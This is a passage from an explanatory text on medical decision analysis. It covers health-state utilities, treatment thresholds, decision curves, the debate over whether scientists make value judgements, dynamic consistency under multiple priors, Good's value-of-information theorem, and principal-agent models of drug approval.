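After Lipman and colleagues corrected each student's answers for that student's own distortions, the gap shrank to between 0.01 and 0.04 and was no longer statistically significant. When they fitted standard curves for these distortions instead, a gap of about 0.1 remained. Discussion doesn't seem to narrow the gap, which stayed about the same when Attema, Bleichrodt and colleagues had students answer in pairs in *A comparison of individual and collective decision making* (2020).

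How much would this matter to a doctor? Suppose a treatment cures a disease but leaves everyone who takes it with the mildest of the three states in the Rotterdam study, while the untreated disease causes the worst. The average weights then give these treatment thresholds:

| Method | Mildest state (slight problems with walking and usual activities) | Worst state (including severe pain) | Treatment threshold |
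|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 0.750 | 0.518 | 52% |
| Time trade-off | 0.665 | 0.390 | 55% |
| Standard gamble, corrected | 0.506 | 0.319 | 73% |
| Time trade-off, corrected | 0.492 | 0.279 | 70% |

The choice of method moves the threshold by only 3 points, because H and B shift together. Correcting the answers moves it by 15 to 21 points. The argument for correcting them is that the rule uses these numbers in an expected-utility sum, so they shouldn't already include loss aversion. But the corrected figures are hard to believe. A weight of 0.49 means that a person would give up about half of their remaining life to be rid of slight problems with walking and daily activities, whereas the Dutch national table gives the same state 0.876. The respondents were also healthy students, and the correction depends on a guess about the starting point they had in mind.

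### Tables, patients and choice surveys

Most decision makers take their weights from a national table instead of interviewing anyone. For the new British table, 1,200 people each valued ten health states by time trade-off in 2023, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*. The EQ-5D-5L is a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Its worst possible state has a value of −0.567, meaning that people on average thought it worse than being dead.

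NICE, which advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, confirmed on 27 August 2026 (ABPI, *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*) that it would replace the old table, which dates from the 1990s, with this one. The new weights are higher on average and closer together, as OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* explains, so treatments that extend life will tend to look better than before, and treatments that improve its quality will tend to look worse.

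A national average can also be wrong for the patient in the room. Edgell and colleagues have the doctor estimate two things for each patient, the probability of disease P and the utility U that the patient would gain from a perfect cure. Treating is better when

U > C/P + (1 − E)

Here C is the utility that every treated patient loses to the treatment itself, and E is the average utility of ill patients after treatment, before subtracting C. The running example has C = 0.05, E = 0.85 and U = 0.60. After a doubtful result, with P = 11.8%, U must be above 0.575, so the doctor treats. If a patient loses only 0.55 to the symptoms (U = 0.55), the doctor should not treat after a doubtful result. After a positive result, U only has to be above 0.24, so the doctor should treat either patient.

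Another method is to show people pairs of imaginary treatments and ask which they would choose. As *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia* notes, such a survey gives only the relative distances between outcomes, so health economists who want QALYs have to anchor those distances with another method. The treatment rule doesn't need an anchor, because H/B is a ratio of two distances.

*Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of this kind to consider a device that, if it works, gives patients an extra year of life with marked physical limitations. The device also raises the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the rate of complications by 10 points. Based on the patients' answers, receiving a device that doesn't work is 3.52 times as bad as missing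 one that does. A patient with those preferences should want the device only if the chance that it works is above 3.52/4.52 = 78%.

The ratio rises steeply with the complication rate, from 1.05 if the device adds 5 points to 10.3 if it adds 12.5, because complications both increase H and reduce B. The threshold rises steadily, by about 13 points for every 2.5 points of added complications. If the device added 15 points, patients would be better off without it even if it worked.

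### Reading the ratio off a threshold

Solving p\* = H/(H + B) for the ratio gives H/B = p\*/(1 − p\*), so anyone who acts on a threshold seems to reveal a ratio of harm to benefit without answering a questionnaire.

Drugs such as tamoxifen lower the risk of breast cancer in healthy women but have side effects. In 2009 the American Society of Clinical Oncology recommended considering them for women whose predicted five-year risk was above 1.66%. That threshold implies an H/B of 0.0166/0.9834, or about 1 to 59. Tamoxifen prevents about half of cancers, so B is an average over the women it helps and those it doesn't. If it does nothing for the other half, the threshold implies that getting breast cancer is about 120 times as bad as taking the drug.

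Utilities can be inferred from a threshold only if somebody chose the threshold to maximise expected utility. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, conclude from the literature that this is uncommon. The 2026 guideline of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres, uses 1.7%, and Dominitz and Manski found no explanation for the figure in its documentation. They also think it odd that the threshold is the same for all women, since age and other illnesses may well change how much harm the drugs do.

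The history of the 1.7% treatment threshold explains it better than any utilities do. The main US trial of tamoxifen for prevention (Fisher and colleagues, 1998) admitted women aged 35 to 59 if their predicted five-year risk of breast cancer was at least 1.66%, roughly the average for a woman of 60. This entry criterion then became the threshold for treatment. Since March 2026, NCCN has also used 1.7% as the point at which to consider an extra MRI scan, and most women over about 58 exceed it (DenseBreast-info's *New NCCN Guidelines Add 5-Year Risk to Breast Screening*). If both thresholds came from expected utility, it would be a coincidence that years of a drug and an extra scan had the same ratio of harm to benefit.

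Other advisers use a different threshold. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Clinical Summary* advises doctors to offer the drugs to women at increased risk, without endorsing any particular risk calculator. Targeted Oncology, a trade publication, reports that "increased risk" means at least 3% over five years. *Reducing the risk of breast cancer*, a review for clinicians, gives the same 3% as the point from which benefits probably outweigh risks. That threshold implies a ratio of about 1 to 32. Because it rests on a comparison of benefits and harms, inferring a ratio from it is better justified than inferring one from 1.66%.

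### Counting an outcome twice

A threshold can also be wrong because the analyst has counted the same event, such as a repeat blood clot, in both the probability and the utilities. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how large this error can be, using a trial of rivaroxaban, an anti-clotting drug, in people who had already had a clot. Over 6 to 12 months, 7.1% of the placebo group had another clot, compared with 1.3% of the rivaroxaban group, an 81% reduction. The drug also increased the rate of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. Suppose a bleed is as bad as a clot.

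If an analyst counts the clot twice by multiplying the benefit by the 7.1% risk, the threshold becomes 0.048/(0.812 × 0.071) = 83%. No patient has an 83% risk of another clot, so nobody would take the drug.

Counting the clot only once gives a threshold of 0.048/0.812 = 5.9% for the risk of another clot, and the average patient in the placebo group had a higher risk. Most patients consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. At the extreme, some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%.

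### Varying the threshold instead of choosing it

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, proposed a way to compare rules without settling on one ratio. For each threshold p\*, they calculate

**net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × p\* / (1 − p\*)**

where true positives are ill people whom the rule treats, false positives are healthy people whom it treats, and N is the size of the group. The last factor is H/B, so the formula converts harm to the healthy into the same units as benefit to the ill. A *decision curve* plots the result against p\*. For the 1,000 people in the running example, the net benefit per 1,000 is:

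| Rule | p\* = 5% | p\* = 11.1% | p\* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat after a positive result | 57.6 | 54.4 | 48.8 |
| Treat after a positive or doubtful result | 75.8 | 56.3 | 22.5 |
| Treat everybody | 52.6 | −12.5 | −125 |

At 11.1% the best rule is worth as much as treating 56.25 ill people and no healthy ones. Multiplying 56.25 by the benefit of 0.40 gives 22.5 utility units.

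The best rule changes when the threshold crosses 1.6%, 11.8% or 57.1%, which are the posterior probabilities for the three results. If the threshold is between 1.6% and 11.8%, the best rule is to treat after a positive or doubtful result.

A doctor who is sure only that the right threshold lies between 2% and 10% can therefore treat after positive and doubtful results without knowing the exact ratio. If the plausible range is 5% to 20%, the curves cross inside it, and choosing between the two middle rules requires a more precise judgement about H and B. Setting a range is also a judgement about utilities, but it is much easier than settling on a single number.

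The formula also leaves out the burden of the test. If the test lowers everyone's utility by 0.002, the loss is 2 units per 1,000 people, or 5 points of net benefit at B = 0.40. For a prediction model, p\* sets both the weight on false positives and the predicted risk above which the doctor treats. Using one number for both is right if the model's predictions are accurate. Dominitz and Manski show that with a flawed model, a different cutoff on the prediction can do better.

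### Can scientists leave the utilities to others?

Neyman and Pearson had already seen that the right balance between two errors depends on their consequences. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that value judgements belong to scientific reasoning itself, as well as to the choice of topics and the use of results. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, he reasoned, but evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

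The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject anything. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave users to combine that probability with their own utilities. Jeffrey argued that a single standard of acceptance would make no sense, because the same hypothesis bears on many decisions. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals. He admitted that science does not look like this, since textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability.

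The running example supports Jeffrey. After a doubtful result, a laboratory can report an 11.8% probability of illness. A doctor who thinks the benefit is eight times the harm will treat, and one who thinks it is seven times the harm will not. If the laboratory reported only "ill" or "not ill", it would be deciding for both doctors, and wrongly for one of them.

Rudner anticipated the reply. He would say that reporting a probability of 11.8% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 11.8%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That seems logically right, but somebody still had to decide that the figures behind the 11.8% were good enough to publish. If doubtful results occurred in 27% of healthy people instead of 25%, the posterior would be 11.0%, just below the treatment threshold of 11.1%. The difference is irrelevant to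 users with a threshold of 30%, so whether the laboratory should have tested more healthy people before publishing depends on whether its users have thresholds near 11%.

Dominitz and Manski show that if a prediction model is correct and the sample is very large, a researcher can estimate the model without knowing anybody's utilities, and every user who then applies the right threshold will choose the best action. If the model is wrong, choosing the model and the threshold together sometimes gives a smaller worst-case loss than estimating the model separately.

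For example, suppose the older half of the 1,000 people have a 15% risk of the illness and the younger half a 5% risk, but a researcher ignores age and reports 10% for everyone. Without a test, a doctor with a threshold of 11.1% treats nobody, although treating the older half would gain 75 × 0.40 − 425 × 0.05 = 8.75 units. A doctor with a threshold of 2% or 30% loses nothing, because the right action is the same for both halves. The researcher therefore needs some idea of the users' thresholds to tell whether leaving out age is harmless. Jeffrey's division of labour works for reporting a good probability, but values still influence which simplifications are acceptable in reaching it.

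Jeffrey's approach of reporting a probability without a verdict also requires someone to supply the utilities. The US National Cancer Institute's breast-cancer calculator follows this approach, giving a woman only her probability. The 1.7% cutoff used to turn that probability into advice is supposed to reflect the harms and benefits of treatment, but it closely matches the entry rule of a 1990s trial.

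## Does choosing the rule beforehand give the same answer as deciding afterwards?

A doctor with a prior, figures for the test and a set of utilities can either choose a complete rule before the test, or wait for the result, calculate the posterior and then choose an action. For a Bayesian who maximises expected utility, both methods lead to the same treatment for every patient. People who hold several priors at once, or whose preferences violate expected utility, may not want to follow the rule they chose beforehand once they see the result.

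### Two routes to the same rule

Raiffa and Schlaifer borrowed the names of the two methods from game theory. In the *normal form*, the decision maker lists every complete rule and picks the one with the highest expected utility. In the *extensive form*, the decision maker uses the posterior to find the best action for each possible result.

Here is the normal form for the three-result test. The last column is the gain over treating nobody, in utility units per 1,000 people.

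| Treat after | Ill people treated | Healthy people treated | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or doubtful | 90 | 270 | +22.50 |
| Positive | 60 | 45 | +21.75 |
| Doubtful | 30 | 225 | +0.75 |
| No result (treat nobody) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any result (treat everybody) | 100 | 900 | −5.00 |
| Positive or negative | 70 | 675 | −5.75 |
| Doubtful or negative | 40 | 855 | −26.75 |
| Negative | 10 | 630 | −27.50 |

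Calculating these gains requires only the head counts and the utilities, without a posterior or Bayes' theorem. The extensive form, which compares each posterior with the treatment threshold, also leads the doctor to treat after a positive or doubtful result.

To see why the two methods always agree, let g(z, a) be the probability of result z multiplied by the expected utility of action a for a person with that result. A rule d assigns the action d(z) to result z, so its expected utility is

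**EU(d) = Σ g(z, d(z))**

where the sum runs over all the results. Each result has its own term, and the action chosen for one result doesn't affect the terms for the others. The sum is therefore largest when every term is as large as possible, which means choosing the best action for each result separately. The probability of the result doesn't influence that choice, because it multiplies the expected utility of both actions equally.

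Each rule's gain in the table is therefore the sum of the net gains found earlier for the results that lead to treatment under that rule. The best rule is to treat only after results with a net gain above zero.

The argument requires the choices to be separate. If the clinic had only 105 doses per 1,000 people, each dose given after a doubtful result would leave one fewer for people with positive results, and the doctor would have to include the value of that lost dose in the calculation.

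Raiffa and Schlaifer preferred the extensive form because someone who already knows the result has to find the best action only for that result. In the normal form, they would first have to work out what to do after every other result that could have occurred. The extra work grows quickly with the number of possible results. With two actions to choose from, a scan with five grades has 32 complete rules and a test with ten possible results has 1,024, but a doctor with one patient and one result only has to compare the two actions.

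The extensive form also separates choosing an action after a test from choosing which test to do. Only the choice of a test requires thinking about results that haven't happened yet.

They still thought the normal form was useful for understanding the problem. A statistician can work out what share of the ill and what share of the healthy each rule treats without a prior or utilities, and followers of Neyman and Pearson already compared rules by these shares. The prior then acts as a set of weights for choosing between a rule that does better for the ill and one that does better for the healthy.

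### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the decision maker has one prior, updates it by Bayes' theorem, maximises expected utility and keeps the same utilities throughout. It also assumes that the rule doesn't affect the probabilities of the results.

Suppose a doctor makes the right plan but, once a result arrives, forgets the prior and reasons as if illness and health had been equally likely. The doctor's posterior odds of illness then equal the likelihood ratio. Even a negative result gives odds of 1 to 7, which is above the threshold of 1 to 8, so the doctor treats everybody. This loses 5 units per 1,000 people, whereas the plan would have gained 22.5.

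Economists call preferences *dynamically consistent* if a plan that was best before some news arrives is still best afterwards. Epstein and Schneider (2003) state that when people's preferences satisfy expected utility both before and after the news, those preferences are dynamically consistent if and only if people update by Bayes' rule.

Utilities can also change. A doctor might plan to treat after a doubtful result, judging the benefit to be eight times the harm, then meet a patient with that result who is frightened of side effects, lower the ratio to seven, and decide not to treat. This may not be a mistake, because the later judgement could be better informed.

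Test results may depend on the rule if, for example, patients who want the treatment learn which questionnaire answers lead to it. Announcing the rule then changes how the test performs, while deciding case by case might not.

The remaining two premises, a single prior and expected utility, have the largest literature because many decision theorists think it can be reasonable to reject them.

### Worst-case reasoning with many priors

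Someone who doesn't know a probability exactly can represent the uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, each of which might be the true one. A common way to decide is to find each option's worst expected result across the set and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. This is the *minimax* criterion, or *maxmin* when outcomes are measured as utilities instead of losses.

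Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, show how this criterion can make the two methods give different answers. A quantity Y is 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. A person will see another quantity X, also 0 or 1, and must then predict Y. A wrong prediction loses one point. The person doesn't know how X and Y are related. X might always equal Y, always differ from it, or be independent of it.

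Before X is known, the rule with the smallest worst-case average loss is to predict 1 whatever X is. It loses 1/3 of a point on average, however X and Y are related. No other rule guarantees a loss this small, because X might be irrelevant to Y, and then any prediction of 0 raises the average loss.

Now suppose the person sees that X is 0. Y might always be 1 in such cases, or it might never be, so either prediction could be certain to be wrong. Tossing a fair coin to choose the prediction limits the expected loss to 1/2, so the person does that. The same reasoning applies if X is 1. The person will therefore toss a coin whatever X is, and lose 1/2 on average, although always predicting 1 would lose only 1/3. The person can foresee all of this before learning X.

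The observation has widened the person's probability for Y from exactly 2/3 to anything between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this *dilation* when every possible observation has this effect. Grünwald and Halpern give a simple example from the statistician Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The probability that the second toss lands heads is 1/2 before anyone sees the first toss, and could be anything from 0 to 1 afterwards. That seems a fair description of what the observer knows, so dilation by itself isn't irrational.

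The problem can arise in medicine too. In *When Ignorance is Bliss*, Grünwald and Halpern imagine a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis and then learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some parts of the city, but the doctor doesn't know whether it is, or where. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern argue that this is often sensible.

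The two answers can differ when the doctor chooses by the worst case. In the running example, suppose the doctor has no test, knows that 10% of the group are ill, and learns a patient's address, whose link to the illness is unknown. The best worst-case rule beforehand is to treat nobody, which has an expected utility of 0.940 whatever the link is. Once the doctor knows the address, the probability of illness could be anything. The worst case is that the patient is ill, which gives a utility of 0.80 with treatment and 0.40 without, so the doctor treats. The same happens for every address, so the doctor treats everybody and expected utility falls to 0.935, even though the address gave no usable information about the illness.

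### Which opponent is the decision maker facing?

The two answers differ because the worst case changes with the observation. After seeing X = 0, the person worries that Y is never 1 when X is 0, and after seeing X = 1, that Y is never 1 when X is 1. These cannot both be true, because Y is 1 two thirds of the time. A person who chooses a rule beforehand has to guard against only one relation between X and Y at a time, while a person who decides afterwards guards against a different one after each observation.

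Grünwald and Halpern explain this as two games against a bookie who wins whatever the person loses. In one game, the bookie chooses the relation between X and Y before anyone sees X. Always predicting 1 is the right strategy, and it's still right after X is known. In the other game, the bookie sees X first and then chooses a relation that fits it. Tossing a coin is right both before and after X is known. Grünwald and Halpern consider both players consistent as long as each keeps to the strategy for their own game.

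Grünwald and Halpern admit that most people don't face a bookie. The games are still useful for deciding which method suits a problem. In the address example, the link between neighbourhood and illness is a fact about the city that was settled before the patient walked in, and nobody changes it after hearing the address. This makes the rule chosen beforehand look much more sensible than the one chosen afterwards.

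According to Grünwald and Halpern, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld regards the conflict as a problem for worst-case reasoning itself, while the statistician Thomas Augustin sees sound arguments for both methods.

Like the Bayesian rule, the rule chosen beforehand is the best response to a single distribution, as Grünwald and Halpern (2014) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*. If the set contains all mixtures of its members, this distribution belongs to the set. In the prediction example, it is the one in which X and Y are independent. Someone who started from that distribution and updated it by Bayes' rule would predict 1 after either value of X. But the distribution depends on the losses, so it isn't a belief about the world in the ordinary sense.

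### When worst-case reasoners can agree with themselves

Epstein and Schneider proved that the conflict disappears, meaning that worst-case preferences are dynamically consistent, if and only if the set of distributions is *rectangular* and the decision maker updates every distribution in it by Bayes' rule. A set is rectangular if we can take the probabilities of X from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities of Y given each value of X from any others, and the combined distribution is always in the set too. The probabilities of Y can come from a different distribution for each value of X.

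The set in the prediction example is not rectangular. It contains distributions in which Y is never 1 when X is 0, and others in which Y is never 1 when X is 1, but none in which both are true. To make the set rectangular, the person would have to add that combination and many others, until the set contained every possible distribution. Tossing a coin would then also be the best rule to choose beforehand, so the two methods would agree, but only because the person had discarded the information that Y is 1 two thirds of the time.

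Rectangular sets are more natural when the uncertainty about each test result is separate. For example, a doctor might know how often each result occurs, and have one study giving a range for the share of ill people among patients who test positive and an unrelated study giving a range for the share among those with doubtful results.

In some problems, the two answers also agree without a rectangular set. Suppose the doctor knows the three-result test exactly but thinks the prior could be anywhere from 8% to 12%. The posteriors rise and fall together, so the set isn't rectangular. But an ill patient has a lower utility than a healthy one whether or not the doctor treats, so 12% is the worst case before the test and after every result. A doctor who reasons from the worst case therefore acts like a Bayesian with a prior of 12%, and treats after a positive or doubtful result whether the choice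 is made beforehand or afterwards.

### Updating only some of the priors

Another response is to change how people update. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, start from an urn of the kind Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. It holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on black than on red. Most would also rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". Both choices avoid unknown probabilities, but no single probability for red can explain both.

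Suppose a person thinks there could be 30 to 50 red balls, and judges each bet by its worst case. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while "black or yellow" might win with probability as low as 7/12. Now suppose someone first draws a ball and says whether it is yellow. If it is, the person wins. If it isn't, the person must choose between betting on black and betting on red. The person plans to bet on red, because that plan amounts to betting on "red or yellow".

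The person then learns that the ball is not yellow. The worst case for a bet on black is 50 red balls, which makes the probability of black 40/90, or 44%. The worst case for a bet on red is 30 red balls, which makes the probability of red 30/70, or 43%. The person therefore now prefers black and abandons the plan.

Hanany and Klibanoff propose updating only those priors that keep the plan optimal. If yellow pays, the person should keep only the priors with 40 to 50 red balls (or some of them) and so stay with red. If yellow pays nothing, the best plan was to bet on black, and the person should keep priors with 30 to 40 red balls.

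Hanany and Klibanoff show that assuming exactly 40 red balls in both cases, which makes the two bets equally good, doesn't always work. They add a third option that pays 19/36 of the prize for certain if the ball is not yellow. This option doesn't change the best plan in either case, but a person who believed there were exactly 40 red balls would take it, because the other bets would win only half the time.

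This method preserves the original plan but violates *consequentialism*, economists' term for the principle that what could have happened but did not should not affect a present choice. Two people who start with the same set of priors and learn the same thing about the same urn will have different beliefs if one would have won on yellow and the other would not. Galanis (2021), in *Dynamic consistency, valuable information and subjective beliefs*, notes that people whose preferences respond to unknown probabilities must give up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency. If a doctor gave up consequentialism, the probability of illness after a positive result could depend on what the doctor would have done after a negative one, which is hard to defend to a patient.

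### Preferences that violate expected utility

The same conflict can arise when every probability is known. Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Expected utility doesn't allow this combination. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million is greater than 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the second implies that it is smaller.

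We can split each choice into two stages. The game has an 89% chance of ending in the first stage. If it doesn't, the person chooses between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. A person with Allais's preferences plans to take the certain million if ending early pays $1 million, but plans to gamble if ending early pays nothing.

But people who reach the second stage face the same choice in both versions. If they look only at what can still happen, they will do the same thing in both and so depart from one of their two plans.

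The philosopher Edward McClennen argued that people can avoid this through *resolute choice*, which means carrying out a plan because they adopted it, even if they would choose differently starting afresh. The economist Mark Machina argued that the risks a person has already run can properly influence later choices. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their method as in the same spirit.

The objection to resolute choice is that a resolute person at the second stage turns down the option that then looks better, for the sake of a possibility that no longer exists. A defender can reply that this person does better by the standard they held at the beginning, and keeps to the plan without being forced. Expected utility maximisers don't have to settle this argument, because they make the same choice whether they plan it in advance or decide at the second stage.

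### Can free information make a decision worse?

The equivalence of the two methods leads almost directly to a result about the value of information. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why people should look for new evidence if they can already base their probabilities on the evidence they have. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that, if information is free, the expected utility of deciding after receiving it is never lower than that of deciding now, and is higher if the information might change the decision.

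The eight rules show why. "Treat everybody" and "treat nobody" ignore the test, and they are the only options for a doctor who doesn't use it. With the test, the doctor can choose from all eight rules, including those two. The best of eight rules cannot be worse than the best of two of them. In the notation used earlier, Good's inequality is

**Σ max g(z, a) ≥ max Σ g(z, a)**

where each maximum is over the actions and each sum is over the results. On the left, the doctor chooses the best action for each result, which gains 22.5 units per 1,000 people. On the right, the doctor must choose one action for everybody, and the best is to treat nobody, which gains 0.

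The theorem concerns expected utility before the result is known, so information can still hurt individual people. Without the test, none of the 900 healthy people would receive treatment, but with it 270 of them do, and each loses 0.05 in utility.

Good's argument had several forerunners. The philosopher Frank Ramsey gave a version of it in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), a note he wrote in the 1920s and never published, as Skyrms and others have pointed out. The Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a similar argument in 1931, to which Torsell (2024) draws attention in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

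In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms explains that the proof assumes gathering the information does not change the facts that matter. His example of a violation is an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, lights it to check. The proof also assumes that decision makers are certain they will update correctly and then choose the best action. The doctor who forgets the prior when a result arrives shows why this certainty matters. Without a test, this doctor treats nobody and loses nothing. With a free test, the doctor treats everybody and loses 5 units per 1,000 people, and so would be better off refusing it.

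The theorem also depends on how we define expected utility. Skyrms shows that it fails in Richard Jeffrey's theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it indicates about the world and not only by what it causes. Suppose a reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if she expects you to take that box alone and leave an open box containing $1,000. Jeffrey's theory recommends taking only the closed box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Now suppose she offers to let you look inside the closed box first, and her predictions are just as reliable for people who look. If you followed Jeffrey's theory, you would refuse. You would take both boxes after looking, whatever you saw, so choosing to look is evidence that the closed box is empty.

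Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. According to *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the unrestricted claim that free information never lowers expected utility is plainly false. Wheeler reports the usual Bayesian view that the supposed exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning, which the decision maker should include in the calculation.

People who decide by the worst case can refuse free information. In the prediction example, a person who expects to toss a coin after seeing X would give up as much as 1/6 of a point to avoid seeing it, since seeing it would raise their expected loss from 1/3 to 1/2. Seidenfeld thought this a serious objection to deciding by the worst case after the observation. Likewise, the person with the urn would rather not be told whether the ball is yellow, because the news would lead them to bet on black. Galanis proved that people always welcome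 information if and only if one half of dynamic consistency holds. That half requires that anyone who would prefer one bet to another after learning that an event has happened also prefers it beforehand, provided that both bets pay the same if the event doesn't happen.

These examples don't contradict Good's theorem, because it assumes a single prior. The harm in them comes from reconsidering the decision after every observation with a new worst case in mind, not from the information itself. A person who can keep to the rule "predict 1 whatever X is" loses nothing by seeing X.

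Something similar can happen to a Bayesian who chooses a prior for convenience. The gain in Good's theorem is an expectation under the decision maker's own prior, but many statisticians use standard "uninformative" priors that don't express anyone's real beliefs. Grünwald and Halpern tested a uniform prior over the possible links between X and Y, with only four earlier cases to learn from. When X was in fact irrelevant and one error had a slightly larger loss than the other, the Bayesian's expected loss was more than 10% higher than that of someone who ignored X. This disadvantage disappears with more cases. But when X always matched Y, the Bayesian made no mistakes even with four cases, while the person who ignored X was wrong half the time.

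## If the two answers agree, why bind oneself to the rule?

A doctor with a single prior and fixed utilities loses nothing by waiting for the test result before deciding whether to treat. A rule chosen beforehand may be only a plan, which the doctor can later ignore. A *commitment* is an arrangement that prevents or penalizes departures from the rule, such as a law, a contract, or prescribing software that refuses the order.

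Binding oneself only removes options, so it can't help someone who would have chosen the same action anyway. It can help when an assumption of the proof fails, either because the rule affects how probable the results are or because the person who decides later reasons less well than the person who planned. Some people also want a binding rule so that others can check the decisions.

### Companies that respond to the cutoff

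A regulator's cutoff affects whether a company tests a useless drug, whereas a doctor's cutoff has no effect on whether a patient is ill. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing. A company that knows its drug is useless and cares only about expected profit will run the trial whenever approval is worth more than 40 times the cost of the trial.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company expects to lose $5 million by testing a useless drug, so it doesn't. If approval is worth $1 billion, it expects to gain $40 million. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs are useless. Cutting the pass rate for useless drugs to 0.5% makes testing them unprofitable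 again, so the stricter test raises the prior probability that a tested drug works, as well as strengthening the evidence from a pass.

This works only if the regulator is bound to the stricter test. Suppose that approving a useless drug does as much harm as approving an effective one does good. Suppose also that trial scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and with mean 0 for useless drugs and 2.49 for effective ones, which reproduces the 5% and 80% pass rates. A regulator bound to a pass rate just under 1% for useless drugs would receive only effective drugs and would pass 56% of them.

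If the regulator announces this test without binding itself to it, it will want to abandon the test. Every drug submitted is effective, so the best action after a failed trial is to approve the drug anyway. Companies foresee this and start testing useless drugs. As more of these arrive, the regulator's Bayesian cutoff rises until useless drugs pass only 1% of the time and their companies just break even. There are then 14.8 useless drugs for every effective one. The regulator still approves 56% of the effective drugs, but 21% of the drugs it approves are useless. It applies Bayes' theorem correctly to the right prior throughout, and does worse than if it had bound itself to the test only because companies anticipate that it will decide this way.

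### Making useless drugs unprofitable

Economists call this a *principal-agent* problem. A principal (here the regulator) sets terms for an agent (here the company) who knows something the principal doesn't. In the model of Bates and colleagues, the company knows whether its drug works, pays for the trial, cannot tamper with the data and wants the highest expected profit. The regulator has no prior. It caps the company's profit at an amount that depends on the trial result, instead of just approving or refusing the drug.

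Companies have no reason to test useless drugs if the average cap for such drugs is no more than the cost of the trial. One way to achieve this is to set the cap at the cost multiplied by the likelihood ratio, because the average likelihood ratio among useless drugs is 1. The three-result test shows this if we read "effective" for "ill" and "useless" for "healthy":

0.70 × 0.143 + 0.25 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 12 = 1

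For a $10 million trial, the caps would be about $1.4 million, $12 million and $120 million. A useless drug would earn at most $10 million on average, which only pays for the trial, while an effective one could earn about $76 million.

An *e-value* is a non-negative score whose average is at most 1 when the drug is useless. Bates and colleagues prove that a menu of caps deters companies with useless drugs exactly when every cap is the trial cost times an e-value. They also prove that only these menus give the regulator the best worst-case result. The worst case is a world in which nearly every candidate is useless, so a regulator that approves nothing does equally well by this standard. They acknowledge that the result is coarse, and recommend offering the widest menu that still deters companies with useless drugs. From that menu, a company with an effective drug would choose an all-or-nothing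 test whose pass rate for useless drugs is the trial cost divided by the value of approval. If approval is worth 40 times the trial's cost, that rate is 2.5%.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not cap profits. Bates and colleagues considered three simplified versions of its practice, with total trial costs of $50 million. Dividing that cost by a placebo's chance of passing under each version gives how much approval must be worth for testing a placebo to break even.

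| Simplified protocol | Chance that a placebo passes | Break-even value of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Two trials, either one significant | 4.94% | $1.0 billion |

The third protocol is looser than the FDA's usual practice, although the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab when one trial was significant and another was not. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' refusal to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which discourage bluffing. Bates and colleagues also report an earlier analysis in which the economist Aleksey Tetenov concluded that a pass rate of up to 15% would still deter companies from seeking approval for useless drugs of average profitability.

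Companies seldom know that a drug is useless, which weakens the protection considerably. In the $100 million example, a company will run the trial as long as it puts the probability that its drug is useless at 93% or less. If every company put that probability at 93%, 47% of approved drugs would be useless, whereas none would be if companies knew for certain whether their drugs worked.

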